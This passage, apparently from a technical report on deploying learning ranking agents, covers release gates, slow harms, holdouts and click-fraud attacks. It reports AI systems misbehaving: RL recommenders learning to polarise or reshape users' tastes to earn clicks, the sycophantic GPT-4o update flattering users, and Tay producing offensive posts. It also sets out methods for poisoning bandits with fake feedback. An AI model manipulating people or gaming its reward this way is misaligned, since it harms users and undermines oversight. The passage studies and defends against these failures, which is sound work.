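In the next step, shadow running, the candidate ranks items for live requests, but readers still see the current policy's ranking. This reveals crashes, slow responses and how much the ranking would change, but not how readers would react.

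Iscan (2026), in *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents*, combines a shadow run with an off-policy gate for a ranker that picks past fixes to show an AI coding agent. A fixed ranker chooses which fixes to show while a bandit scores the same fixes. The bandit qualifies for a small live trial only if the log has enough relevant data, false matches are rare, a lower bound on its doubly robust estimate beats the fixed ranker by a margin, responses are fast and the case is low-risk. Iscan did not demonstrate the live trial. The estimate is also limited because the fixed ranker always picks its top fix. The log therefore has no outcomes for fixes that only the bandit would have picked, and the estimate for those depends on the reward model. Extra computation, mostly for reporting, raised the 95th-percentile time per test case from 447 to 852 milliseconds.

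Serving the update to a small share of live traffic, often called a canary release, gives the first direct evidence of how readers respond. Its main benefit is limiting the damage before outcome data arrives. Suppose an update raises the hide rate from 2% to 3% on a site with 100,000 sessions a day, and the data takes a day to arrive. In that day, readers would hide stories in 1,000 extra sessions at full traffic, but in only 10 if the update served 1% of traffic. However, the alarm from the previous section needs about 1,350 sessions to detect the rise, which adds another day and a third at 1,000 sessions a day. The operator has to freeze the version on trial throughout, or the results will come from a mixture of versions.

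### Limiting how far the ranking can move

An operator can also limit the size of each update. If the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at most 0.05, at most 5% of showings change. If no story's hide rate is above 10%, such an update can raise the overall hide rate by at most half a percentage point, whatever the agent has learned. But 20 such updates in the same direction could replace every showing.

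PRPO, the method Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke propose in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2024), removes the incentive during training to rank items too differently from a ranker known to be safe. Earlier methods trained on a cautious lower estimate of the new ranking's performance. The protection those methods give depends on the assumed click model, as *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a cautious doubly robust method became unsafe when users behaved unexpectedly, while PRPO stayed safe even when the simulated behaviour was as hostile as possible.

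*BubbleRank* (Li, Kveton and colleagues, 2018) limits exploration itself, so that no item ever appears more than one place from its position in the current base list. The algorithm starts with an existing list as its base and randomly swaps neighbours, first in positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, then in 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. When a reader clicks exactly one item of a pair, that item gains a point over the other. Once the lower item has a large enough lead, the swap becomes permanent.

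The guarantee concerns pairs of items in the wrong order, with the less attractive item on top. With high probability, no list of K items ever contains more than K/2 wrong pairs beyond those in the original list. For ten items shown five million times, there is at least a 99.998% probability that no list ever has more than 5 extra wrong pairs out of 45.

Li and colleagues tested this with simulated clicks based on search logs from Yandex. BubbleRank never broke the limit. In the first 100 rounds, CascadeKL-UCB broke it about 24 times, and BatchRank and TopRank between 57 and 84 times. BubbleRank learns slowly, though. In the five-million-round setting, it needs about 6,200 deciding clicks to make the swap permanent if 60% of them favour the lower item. It lost fewer clicks than BatchRank and TopRank early on but more over all five million rounds. The delay is worst for an excellent item at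 the bottom of the list, because few readers see it there and it can rise only one place at a time.

BubbleRank also assumes that tastes stay the same. Once it has settled the order of two items, it never tests that order again, which would be a serious fault on a news page. "Attractive" here means likely to attract clicks, so a list with clickbait on top can satisfy the guarantee.

Conservative bandits limit the total loss instead. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that at every moment t the agent's expected reward so far is at least a share 1 − α of what a default choice would have earned:

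μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) t μ₀,

where μ(s) is the expected reward of the choice at step s and μ₀ is that of the default. The agent keeps a budget, which is the left side minus the right. Suppose the default has a 5% click rate and α is 10%. Each default showing adds 0.5 of a percentage point to the budget. An untried story might get no clicks, so showing it could cost 4.5 points. The agent must therefore show the default nine times for each early experiment. When it has enough evidence that a story's click rate is above 4.5%, it can show that story freely.

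Wu and colleagues prove that this caution adds an extra loss inversely proportional to α, so halving the permitted loss doubles the extra loss. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to choices that depend on context, as a ranker's choices do.

A running total can hide a bad period, though. If the agent earns a 6% click rate for a million showings, it gets 15,000 more clicks than the required 4.5%. It could then show worthless stories 333,000 times, with no clicks at all, without breaking the rule. BubbleRank's guarantee applies to every list, so it doesn't have this weakness.

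The idea is also harder to apply in full reinforcement learning. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default policy may not immediately rebuild the budget, because earlier choices affect the present situation. For example, a reader annoyed by yesterday's experiment may still be annoyed today, even under the default policy.

### Small losses that pass every test

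All these gates can fail if each update is compared only with the version before it. Suppose an operator accepts any daily update that loses no more than 0.5% against yesterday's version. An agent that loses 0.2% a day passes every time, but after 180 updates its reward is about 70% of the original (0.998¹⁸⁰). If the operator instead compared each update with a reference policy saved on the first day, the agent would exceed the limit at the third update.

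The fixed comparison is also much easier to make because the loss accumulates. The last column below gives the number of visits each policy needs for the total loss to equal three standard errors, assuming an original click rate of 5%.

| Updates | Loss against yesterday | Loss against the first day | Visits needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 85 million |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 9.5 million |
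| 30 | 0.2% | 5.8% | 98,000 |
| 90 | 0.2% | 16.5% | 12,000 |
| 180 | 0.2% | 30.3% | 3,200 |

Few sites could detect one day's loss, but many could detect a month's.

Noise can also move the baseline. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes AI agents that propose changes to the recommenders in DASHEN, NetEase's gaming-community app. The agents write the code, train each new model and test it on stored data. Although this system doesn't learn from live responses, it also produces a long chain of updates. A candidate that beats the current version's score by a set margin in a single run becomes the version that later candidates must beat. If it won by luck, every later candidate is compared with a baseline that wasn't a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet", after the system's command for accepting a candidate.

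The analysis covered 1,586 evaluations from two parts of the app. The middle half of the candidates' score differences spanned about 0.0012, compared with a reference margin of 0.001. That range includes both real differences and noise, and the feature that would have adjusted the margin for noise was turned off. The system accepted 4% to 5% of candidates, roughly what an ordinary test at the 5% level would accept if no candidate had any effect.

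Some of the improvements were probably real, since nine releases showed gains in live tests, but the records don't link those gains to particular offline wins. The increases in viewing time add up to 10.83%, but each was measured in a separate test against the version then in use. Only a comparison with the version from before the first release would measure the total gain. Engineers still chose which candidates reached live tests and full release, so the immediate risk was wasted experiments, not harm to users. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a winning run before the baseline changes, but they haven't tested this.

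A frozen policy is a poor reference for a news page because it goes stale within a day, as MSN's did, so a learning agent could get much worse and still beat it. A rule that stays current, such as the editors' order, is a better reference. The operator can also set fixed limits on hides and complaints. If the current policy explores enough, IPS can use today's log to estimate how many clicks the reference policy would have received, without showing it to anyone, but measuring slow effects on readers requires a holdout.

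### The GPT-4o release that passed its tests

A gate can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed a chatbot rather than a ranker, but it went through most of the stages above. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tested the model on stored questions, had experienced staff try it by hand, ran safety checks and then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test.

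The results on stored questions generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. The A/B test measured side-by-side preferences, usage and thumbs ratings, but the update had also added thumbs ratings to the training reward, so part of the test measured what the model had learned to maximise. The safety checks that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

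OpenAI overruled a vague warning from some testers, who felt that the model was slightly off. Some testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

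OpenAI then said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned early trials with volunteers for some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its account has no figures for how often testers' doubts are justified, so we don't know how many good updates this rule will hold back. If a ranking agent updates every few minutes, staff could apply such a rule only to occasional releases, with automatic limits on the versions in between.

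## Finding harms that appear slowly

A release test lasts days or weeks, but some harms take months to develop. Suppose a new policy makes readers click 5% more but drives away an extra 1% of them each month. After two weeks, total clicks are still about 4.5% higher than under the old policy. They fall below the old level in the fifth month, and after a year they are 7% lower (1.05 × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.93).

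This loss does not show up in clicks per active reader, a common measure, which stays 5% higher all year because the readers who leave drop out of the average. To detect the loss, the operator has to average clicks over everyone originally assigned to the policy, counting those who left as zero.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, simulated a slow harm on a streaming service that adds adverts between videos. They added artificial effects to 14 days of click records from 41,768 users. Advert clicks rose, then fell back as viewers learned to ignore the adverts, and about a fifth of viewers eventually left. An ordinary analysis of the first week gave an effect of +0.32. The estimated long-run effect on viewers who stayed was +0.02. The change in remaining lifetime value, which adds up future clicks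 and counts departed viewers as zero, was −0.70.

The method fits exponential curves to the data and extends them into the future. This test was easy because the artificial effects were also exponential and about 90% of the departures came within a week. The simulation shows why departures matter, but it doesn't show that two weeks of data can predict a loss that builds up over a year.

### Google's test with the same adverts for both groups

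A classic solution comes from Google's search adverts, where engineers set the policies and no agent was learning. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured whether people learn to ignore adverts. Simionato and colleagues still use one of the study's designs as a baseline. According to internal Google slides (2023), released in a US court case, this effect usually takes weeks to become observable.

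Running an ordinary test for longer doesn't isolate a slow effect, because the immediate difference between two advert policies also changes with the seasons and with other updates. These changes can be larger than the slow effect, and Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for them with a statistical model.

They therefore added a later period in which both groups saw the same adverts. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had seen before. Suppose one group sees extra adverts for three months while the other sees the usual number. Both then see the usual number, and the first group clicks on 4.5% of adverts while the second clicks on 5%. The extra adverts have made people 10% less likely to click.

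This design gives no results until the treatment ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added a daily comparison. Each day they drew a new random group from people who usually saw the ordinary adverts and showed them the new ones for that day only. They compared this group with people who had seen the new adverts since the start. Both groups saw the same adverts that day, so the difference between them measured how far habits had changed.

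Across ten changes to Google's advert system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. If such a shift is 63% complete after 30 days, a two-week test captures 37% of the final effect and a three-month test captures 95%. Google usually ran its treatments for about three months.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked drove the change. The team built a model that predicted the long-run effect from short-run measures. It had very few data points, since each took months to collect, and the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. After finding strong long-run effects on mobile search, Google cut the number of adverts there by about 50% over two years.

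To use this design with a ranking agent, the operator has to freeze the shared policy. The policy also shouldn't be personalised, because one that uses each reader's past clicks would show the two groups different stories. A fixed list, such as the editors' order, avoids both problems.

### Keeping some people on the reference policy

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the reference policy for a long time. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a group of users who get none of the changes. Comparing this group with other users measures the combined long-run effect of everything the platform released. Collis used Facebook's group as a nine-year experiment on adverts, because people can take a long time to adjust to them.

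A holdout needs enough people to detect a small change. On a service with 10 million users, a 1% holdout has 100,000 people. If 90% of users return each month, chance typically moves the holdout's return rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so a difference of 0.3 points would be clear. On a site with 100,000 readers, a 1% holdout has only 1,000 people, so the difference would need to be about 3 points to be clear.

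A single holdout can't show which versions of the agent caused the harm, but starting a new holdout each quarter can help. Suppose one group has been on the reference policy since January and another switched to it in April. Both groups now get the same policy, so any difference between them is a lasting effect of the versions that ran from January to March.

The agent shouldn't train on the holdout's records. They come from a safer policy, so training on them might slow the drift that the operator wants to measure. With a 1% holdout, leaving them out removes only 1% of the training data.

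A holdout also misses harm that reaches everyone through the supply of content. If an agent favours lurid stories, writers may produce more of them, and readers in the holdout will see them too. To measure this, the operator has to randomise the people who make the content. Lada, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this on Facebook in *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling*. They showed posts from a random 2% of producers to more of their followers. These producers got 26% more likes than a control group but posted only 0.19% more on average. In a more responsive group, posting rose by about 1.5%, with a margin of error of 1.1 points.

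*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) describes what may be the same process at the games platform Roblox. Tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect before launch, but later analyses found a gain, perhaps because creators had redesigned their images to suit the format. Changes to the ranking objective also brought larger gains after launch than in tests. Zheng and Zhao give no figures, and other changes on the platform could have contributed. Their examples are all improvements, but the harm from a bad change could grow after launch in the same way.

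### When both groups train one model

A comparison between two learning agents can give wrong results even over a short period, because many operators put the records from both groups into one training log. Each agent then learns from the other's choices.

In the earlier example, story B has a click rate of 5% and story A has one of 4%. An agent that never explores has a 28% chance of ceasing to show B after an unlucky start, so its average click rate is 4.72%. An agent that explores on 33% of visits, choosing between the two stories at random, does better, with an average of 4.835%.

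Now suppose the two agents share a log. The first agent learns from the second agent's exploration that B is better, so it always shows B and gets 5%. The second agent still shows A on some visits and gets 4.835%. The test favours the agent that doesn't explore, but after launch that agent no longer has the other's exploration to learn from.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal can happen in general. On its own, an agent that never explores loses reward in proportion to the number of visits. When it shares data with a suitable exploring agent, its total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring agent's loss keeps growing. If the worse agent is worse because it explores too much, however, sharing data doesn't change which agent performs better.

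One proposed warning sign is a drop in the overall result as the operator gradually gives the apparent winner more traffic. A drop may mean that the winner depended on the other agent's data. In the example, the overall click rate is 4.92% when the traffic is split equally and 4.72% when the first agent has all of it. On a busy site, though, even 1% of traffic may supply enough exploration, so the warning might come only at the very end of the shift.

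Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this distortion symbiosis bias. They simulated 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommenders, one of which chose at random. In the worst cases, an ordinary test overstated users' acceptance rate for recommendations nearly tenfold.

Brennan and colleagues also looked for the bias in a live test on a large recommender, which assigned whole countries to one of two policies. The new policy promoted recently published content. Viewers in countries on the old policy also watched more recent content if their viewing overlapped strongly with that of countries on the new one. Countries on the new policy showed no such pattern. Shared training data would produce this result, but it is a correlation between countries, and they acknowledge that it isn't rigorous proof.

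An agent trained on shared data can also learn something false. Suppose one agent has data on which readers are commuting and shows them short stories, and commuters click more on everything. A second agent without this data may learn from the shared log that short stories attract more clicks. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulated a similar error. When each day's policy trained only on the previous day's log, the error disappeared after a day, but in an A/B test with a shared log it could become entrenched.

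### What separate training data costs

The obvious remedy is to train each agent only on its own group's records. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, measured the drawbacks in a simulated video service, repeating each test 100 times with 1.28 million users per test. The two policies differed slightly in how much weight they gave to finishing a video and to watching for a long time. The table gives the results for the share of short videos shown, where an average error of 0.01 means one percentage point.

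| Training data | Average error, equal groups | Spread between repeated tests, equal groups | Average error, 20% of users on the new policy | False alarms when both groups had the same policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 4% |
| Separate | −0.003 | 0.015 | −0.019 | 94% |
| Shared, with weights | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 45% |

When the groups were equal in size, separating their data removed most of the bias but made the results 7.5 times as variable. An operator would have to average about 56 such tests to match the precision of one test with shared data. When only 20% of users got the new policy, the bias was as large as with shared data, but in the opposite direction, because the new policy's model had too few records to learn well.

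The false alarms instead occur because a standard test treats every user as independent, even though all the users in a group get their recommendations from one model. An unlucky start for that model affects everyone in the group. The standard formula put the uncertainty at 0.001, a fifteenth of the true spread. Training several copies of each model on separate users would reveal this spread, but each copy would have even less data.

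Si's own remedy keeps all the records but weights them. A second model estimates, from each record's contents, the probability that it came from the new policy's group. If the groups are the same size and 60% of the records of a certain kind came from the new policy's group, each of those records gets a weight of 1.2 (0.6/0.5) when training the new policy and 0.8 (0.4/0.5) when training the old one. This worked well in the A/B tests, but a false-alarm rate of 45% is still far too high.

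*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) compared the options in a live system that bids for advertising space. The new model first handled all the traffic for two days, which produced a reference version trained without the old model's data. This version later ran beside versions trained on mixed records. Its cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 with shared data and 10.74 with separate data, so separating the data barely helped. A version that kept the old model's records only when the new model would have bid at least as much had a cost per click of 20.02.

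The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison covered one advertiser for three days and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The reference version's range runs from 13.33 to 32.16. The reference version was also trained on data from earlier days than the others, so changes in the market may explain part of the gap.

When the agents' data must be separate, Brennan and colleagues mention that the operator can give the two agents equally large groups and leave everyone else on the old policy, outside the comparison. Both agents then lose the same amount of data, although the loss may affect one more than the other.

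### Alternating policies by the hour

Separate training data can't help when the two groups compete for the same things. At Lyft, a matching policy that moves drivers to better places helps every rider in the city, including those matched by the old policy, so comparing groups of riders would miss much of the benefit.

Azagirre and colleagues therefore used a switchback test, in which everyone in a region has the same policy at any one time. In a simplified version of their design, the first week is divided into two-hour blocks. A random draw for each block decides whether the old or the new policy runs in the first hour, and the other runs in the second. In the second week, each hour gets the policy it didn't have in the first, so both policies run once at each hour of the week, such as Friday at 6 p.m. Each region has its own draws, and the analysis leaves out the data around each switch.

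The new policy took two to three hours to show its full effect, because it could only move drivers by assigning them real trips. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours, which made the test much longer. A region has 168 one-hour periods a week but only 28 six-hour periods. Discarding the first three hours of each six-hour period also removes half the data.

The test ran for a month across Lyft's regions. The share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. These are useful guardrail metrics because the agent's reward was drivers' earnings.

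A switchback test can't detect most slow harms to users. Each rider experiences both policies, so if one gives up on the service after a month, the loss doesn't show up as a difference between them. Li and colleagues point out a similar problem in shopping, where a customer may see a product under one policy and buy it under the other. The operator also has to decide whether a learning agent keeps learning while the other policy is running. If it does, it trains on the other policy's data, and if it stops, its knowledge may go out of date.

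### Agents that change what people want

An agent can raise its reward by finding items that people like or by changing what people like. Suppose a reader clicks calm political stories 5% of the time and angry ones 3% of the time. After she sees ten angry stories, her taste changes, and she clicks angry stories 8% of the time. A bandit compares 5% with 3% and shows her the calm stories.

Full reinforcement learning may choose differently, depending on how much weight it gives to future clicks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the calm stories get a discounted total of 0.50 clicks and the furious ones 0.47, so the agent keeps showing the calm ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 5.0 and 7.5, so the agent does better by first making the reader angrier. It needs no concept of anger to do this, because it only has to learn which sequences of stories get more clicks.

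*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) reports a simulation of political content recommendation. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations because this made them more likely to click on later ones.

Choosing a short-sighted agent reduces the incentive but may not remove it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in toy environments that an outer process that tunes the learning algorithm can bring the incentive back. An operator might do something similar by running several bandits for months and keeping the one with the most clicks. The paper's remedy is to move the learners between groups of users, so that a learner doesn't benefit from the changes it caused.

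In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's tastes, using a model of users trained on past interactions. They then penalised recommenders for moving tastes outside a safe range, such as the change expected without any recommender. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. On a real service, the predictions would be least reliable for recommenders unlike those that produced the past interactions.

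All three studies simulated users whose tastes changed by rules the researchers wrote. Live evidence supports only part of the mechanism. Google's study shows that a system's choices can change how people respond to it later. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting change in a more important setting. The experiment randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. People kept following accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

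Neither study shows a live agent learning to change people because the change raised its reward. To test for that, an operator would need to run an agent that maximizes long-term reward and one that maximizes short-term reward on separate groups of users for months, then show both groups the same stories. An agent's reward can keep rising as it adapts to tastes it has changed, so the reward doesn't show whether the change was good for anyone.

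### Asking people what they wanted to see

An outside check on the reward can be fairly simple. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed by asking users about posts from both versions of their own feeds. The engagement-based ranking showed more emotional posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

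The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may have favoured posts that agreed with users' views. Stated preferences can therefore be used to check the reward, but they aren't necessarily a better replacement for it. The audit covered one platform at one point in time, so it doesn't show whether the ranking was getting worse.

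An operator could repeat such a survey every month to find out. Each of 1,000 readers would see two unlabeled stories, one chosen by the agent and one by the reference policy, and say which they would rather have been shown. If readers had no preference, the result would typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points by chance, so a 55% vote for the reference policy would be strong evidence against the agent. Some of the readers should come from the holdout, because the agent may already have changed what the others say they want.

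## Telling manipulated feedback from real change

Anyone who can send clicks to a ranking system can deliberately change what it learns, including people paid to click. *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) cites a report that some Amazon sellers paid $10,000 a month to firms that promised them top positions.

Suppose a new item has 10 clicks from 200 real views, a click rate of 5%. If someone adds 40 false views that all end in a click, its recorded rate rises to 21% (50 clicks in 240 views). The same 40 false views would raise the rate of an established item with 20,000 real views from 5% to only 5.2%. Raising that item's rate to 21% would take about 4,000 false views.

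If the best rival has a click rate of 6%, the agent now puts the new item first. The item's recorded rate falls back to 6% after about 3,560 more real views, and by then readers have clicked about 36 fewer times than they would have on the rival. The loss is larger when traffic is heavy between updates. MSN's top article appeared on about 206,000 page views between model updates, so the same mistake there would lose at least 2,000 clicks.

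The operator should therefore watch most closely where real data is scarce, as with new items, rare searches and languages with few users. Even a popular item can have little data in some regions. If the agent learns a separate click rate for each region, 40 false clicks can still mislead it in a region with 200 views.

### What an attack costs in theory

Theorists study how fast the amount of tampering an attack requires grows with T, the number of choices the learner makes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) assume an attacker who sees every choice and can alter its reward before the learner receives it. They prove that this attacker can make two standard bandit algorithms choose a poor item almost every time, with total tampering that grows only with the logarithm of T. That logarithm is only 50% larger at a billion choices than at a million.

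The attack takes little manipulation because the learner gets feedback only on the options it tries. A good learner soon stops trying options that look poor, so the attacker has to falsify only a few trials of the better ones. Inflating the poor item's own rewards takes far more manipulation, in proportion to T, because every showing produces another poor result to disguise. An operator who looks only for items that suddenly do well could therefore miss the first kind of attack, which initially appears as good items losing clicks.

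*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) presents an attack on the UCB algorithm that needs less manipulation of the rewards. The total manipulation grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the paper proves that no attack can succeed with much less.

The logarithmic result for learners that explore at random assumes that they explore less over time. An agent like MSN's, which explores on 33% of visits indefinitely, keeps collecting real evidence about every article, so the attacker has to keep falsifying it. However, if randomly chosen articles have a click rate one percentage point below the favourite's, this exploration lowers the overall click rate by a third of a point.

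*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the logarithmic result to ranked lists and yes-or-no clicks. One of its attacks works against any ranking algorithm that learns from clicks. But the paper also assumes an attacker who can alter real readers' clicks, which would usually require access to the operator's data pipeline.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, consider an outsider who can only add fake records with ordinary values. The number of fake records needed still grows only logarithmically. In a simulation based on film ratings, the learner chose the least popular of ten films 99.68% of the time, compared with 0.02% when the same number of fake records arrived at random times. The successful attack relied on the learner's internal counts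 and estimates, which outsiders can rarely see. The simulated learner also had no filters and didn't distinguish between users.

Golrezaei and colleagues' model resembles a shop, where customers scan down a list of products and fake users click or withhold clicks. They prove that on the order of (log T)² fake users, where T is the number of visitors, can leave standard rankers permanently wrong. For a million visitors, (log T)² is about 190, although the theorem leaves out a constant factor. The rankers fail because they rely on early estimates and get little feedback on products low in the list.

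All these results describe what could happen but don't measure how often it does. *IndirectAD* (2025), a study of attacks on public datasets, warns that its results are not direct evidence about industrial platforms, where attackers also have to pay for accounts and get past bot detection.

### What Microsoft disclosed about Tay

The best-known case of hostile teaching is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours, Tay was repeating racially and politically charged messages and then producing its own, as eWeek reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. It had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

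Microsoft blamed Tay's behavior on a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, but did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) noted. This explanation does not establish whether users' messages changed Tay's underlying model or whether Tay mostly repeated what people fed it, so Tay is weak evidence about poisoned learning. Microsoft had tested Tay with a small group of users, but such a trial can easily miss an attack that begins only when the system opens to everyone.

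### Signs of an attack and signs of a trend

An alarm can detect a sudden rise in clicks but can't identify the cause. The table gives the patterns an operator might expect.

| Sign | Attack | Breaking news | New fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A few very active ones, or many new ones | Many, both old and new | A group of enthusiasts, then others |
| Timing | Sudden, with no outside event | Sudden, after an outside event | Gradual, over days or weeks |
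| Other items | One item rises, or its rivals fall | Stories on the same subject rise too | Similar items rise too |
| Later satisfaction | Few people read on, buy or return | Readers stay and look for more | Purchases and return visits rise too |

Later satisfaction is useful because it is harder to fake than a click. A Google patent reproduced on USPTO.report describes a score for search results that divides long views by all clicks. If 6 of the new item's 10 real clicks led to long views and the 40 false visitors left at once, the score would fall from 60% to 12% while the click rate quadrupled. However, clickbait produces the same pattern without any fraud, and a false visitor can fake a long view by leaving the page open. A low score may therefore justify moving an item down, but not banning the accounts that clicked on it.

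In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) look for distorted results before they look at accounts. For each item and period, their method measures how far the ratings differ from the item's usual pattern, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. Every account that took part gets the resulting score, which may be negative. A busy honest account takes part in both normal and distorted periods, so its scores tend to cancel out. An account that keeps appearing in distorted periods builds up a high total.

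A test of this method added artificial manipulators to historical Amazon reviews. When each manipulator acted only once, the method did no better than chance. When accounts were reused the most, it ranked a manipulator above an ordinary account about 80% of the time. The method doesn't cover throwaway accounts. It also needs a reference that is still valid, so a real change in taste can also look like distortion.

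### How often the signs mislead

The best result from a deployed system comes from YouTube. *In a World That Counts* (2015) describes a search for groups of accounts that posted fake comments. Reviewers confirmed that all the accounts in the first tier of suspects were fake. Of 100 accounts sampled from tightly connected groups in the second tier, they confirmed that 98 were fake and were unsure about the other two. This is strong evidence that the flags were accurate, but it doesn't show how many fake accounts the system missed.

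Other review processes have done much worse. *An Application of Random Walk on Fake Account Detection Problem* (2019) cites an earlier finding that only about 5% of the social network accounts under review were fake.

The share of flagged clicks that are actually fake also depends on how common fraud is. In experiments reported in *Clicktok* (Nagaraja and Shah, 2019), one detector caught about 81% of stealthy fake clicks and wrongly flagged 110 in every 100,000 real ones. At those rates, 88% of flagged clicks would be fake if 1% of all clicks were fake, but only 42% would be if 0.1% were.

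New attacks are harder to recognise than familiar ones. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) tested a classifier on coordinated activity on Twitter. With weekly data on campaigns it had already seen, about 98% of its alerts were correct. On unseen campaigns and communities, 28% to 64% were correct, depending on the test. Three of the ten days with the most false alerts could be clearly traced to members of the US Congress or UK Parliament responding to a real event, such as the 2019 State of the Union address.

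Even a correct finding of coordination doesn't prove manipulation, because activists and fans coordinate too. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

A lack of alerts may also be misleading. *AlignPoison* (2026) reports that, in tests of an attack on recommenders, a detector set to flag 1% of real users caught at most 1.2% of the fake ones. Operators can reasonably delay learning or ask for human review based on these signs, but they should have stronger evidence before punishing anyone.

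### Limiting what each account can teach

One easy defence is to count only clicks that match a logged display. With MSN's settings, each article other than the favourite appears on 1.65% of visits, so an attacker would need about 2,400 false visits to get 40 false views of one, which would leave much more evidence for a detector to find.

A cap limits each account's influence. The Google patent proposes one vote per browser cookie or internet address for each search and result, although a patent doesn't show that Google used the design. A cap of one view per account would hold the new item's rate to 6.9% instead of 21% if the 40 false views came from four accounts, but it would have no effect if they came from 40.

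Accounts can be very cheap. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes a client who bought 2,290 YouTube accounts for $251.90, or about 11 cents each. Different real people created them, so methods that look for a shared creator can't be expected to catch them. Caps also discard real information, because everyone in an office may share one internet address and an enthusiast's tenth visit may be as sincere as the first.

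Delaying the use of clicks from new accounts gives detectors more time and makes attackers hold accounts for longer, though a patient attacker can wait until the accounts are old enough. The delay does the most harm when real change brings in new people. Suppose a big story attracts newcomers, who now make up 30% of readers. If they click it 10% of the time and regular readers click it 4% of the time, the true rate is 5.8%, but the agent learns 4% during the delay.

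### Learners that tolerate some false feedback

Other defences make the learner more cautious. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) presents a bandit algorithm whose losses grow in proportion to the total corruption, even when that total isn't known in advance. A learner that performs very well on clean data can't avoid such growth. In the opening example, 40 false clicks led to the loss of about 36 real ones, even though the agent eventually corrected itself.

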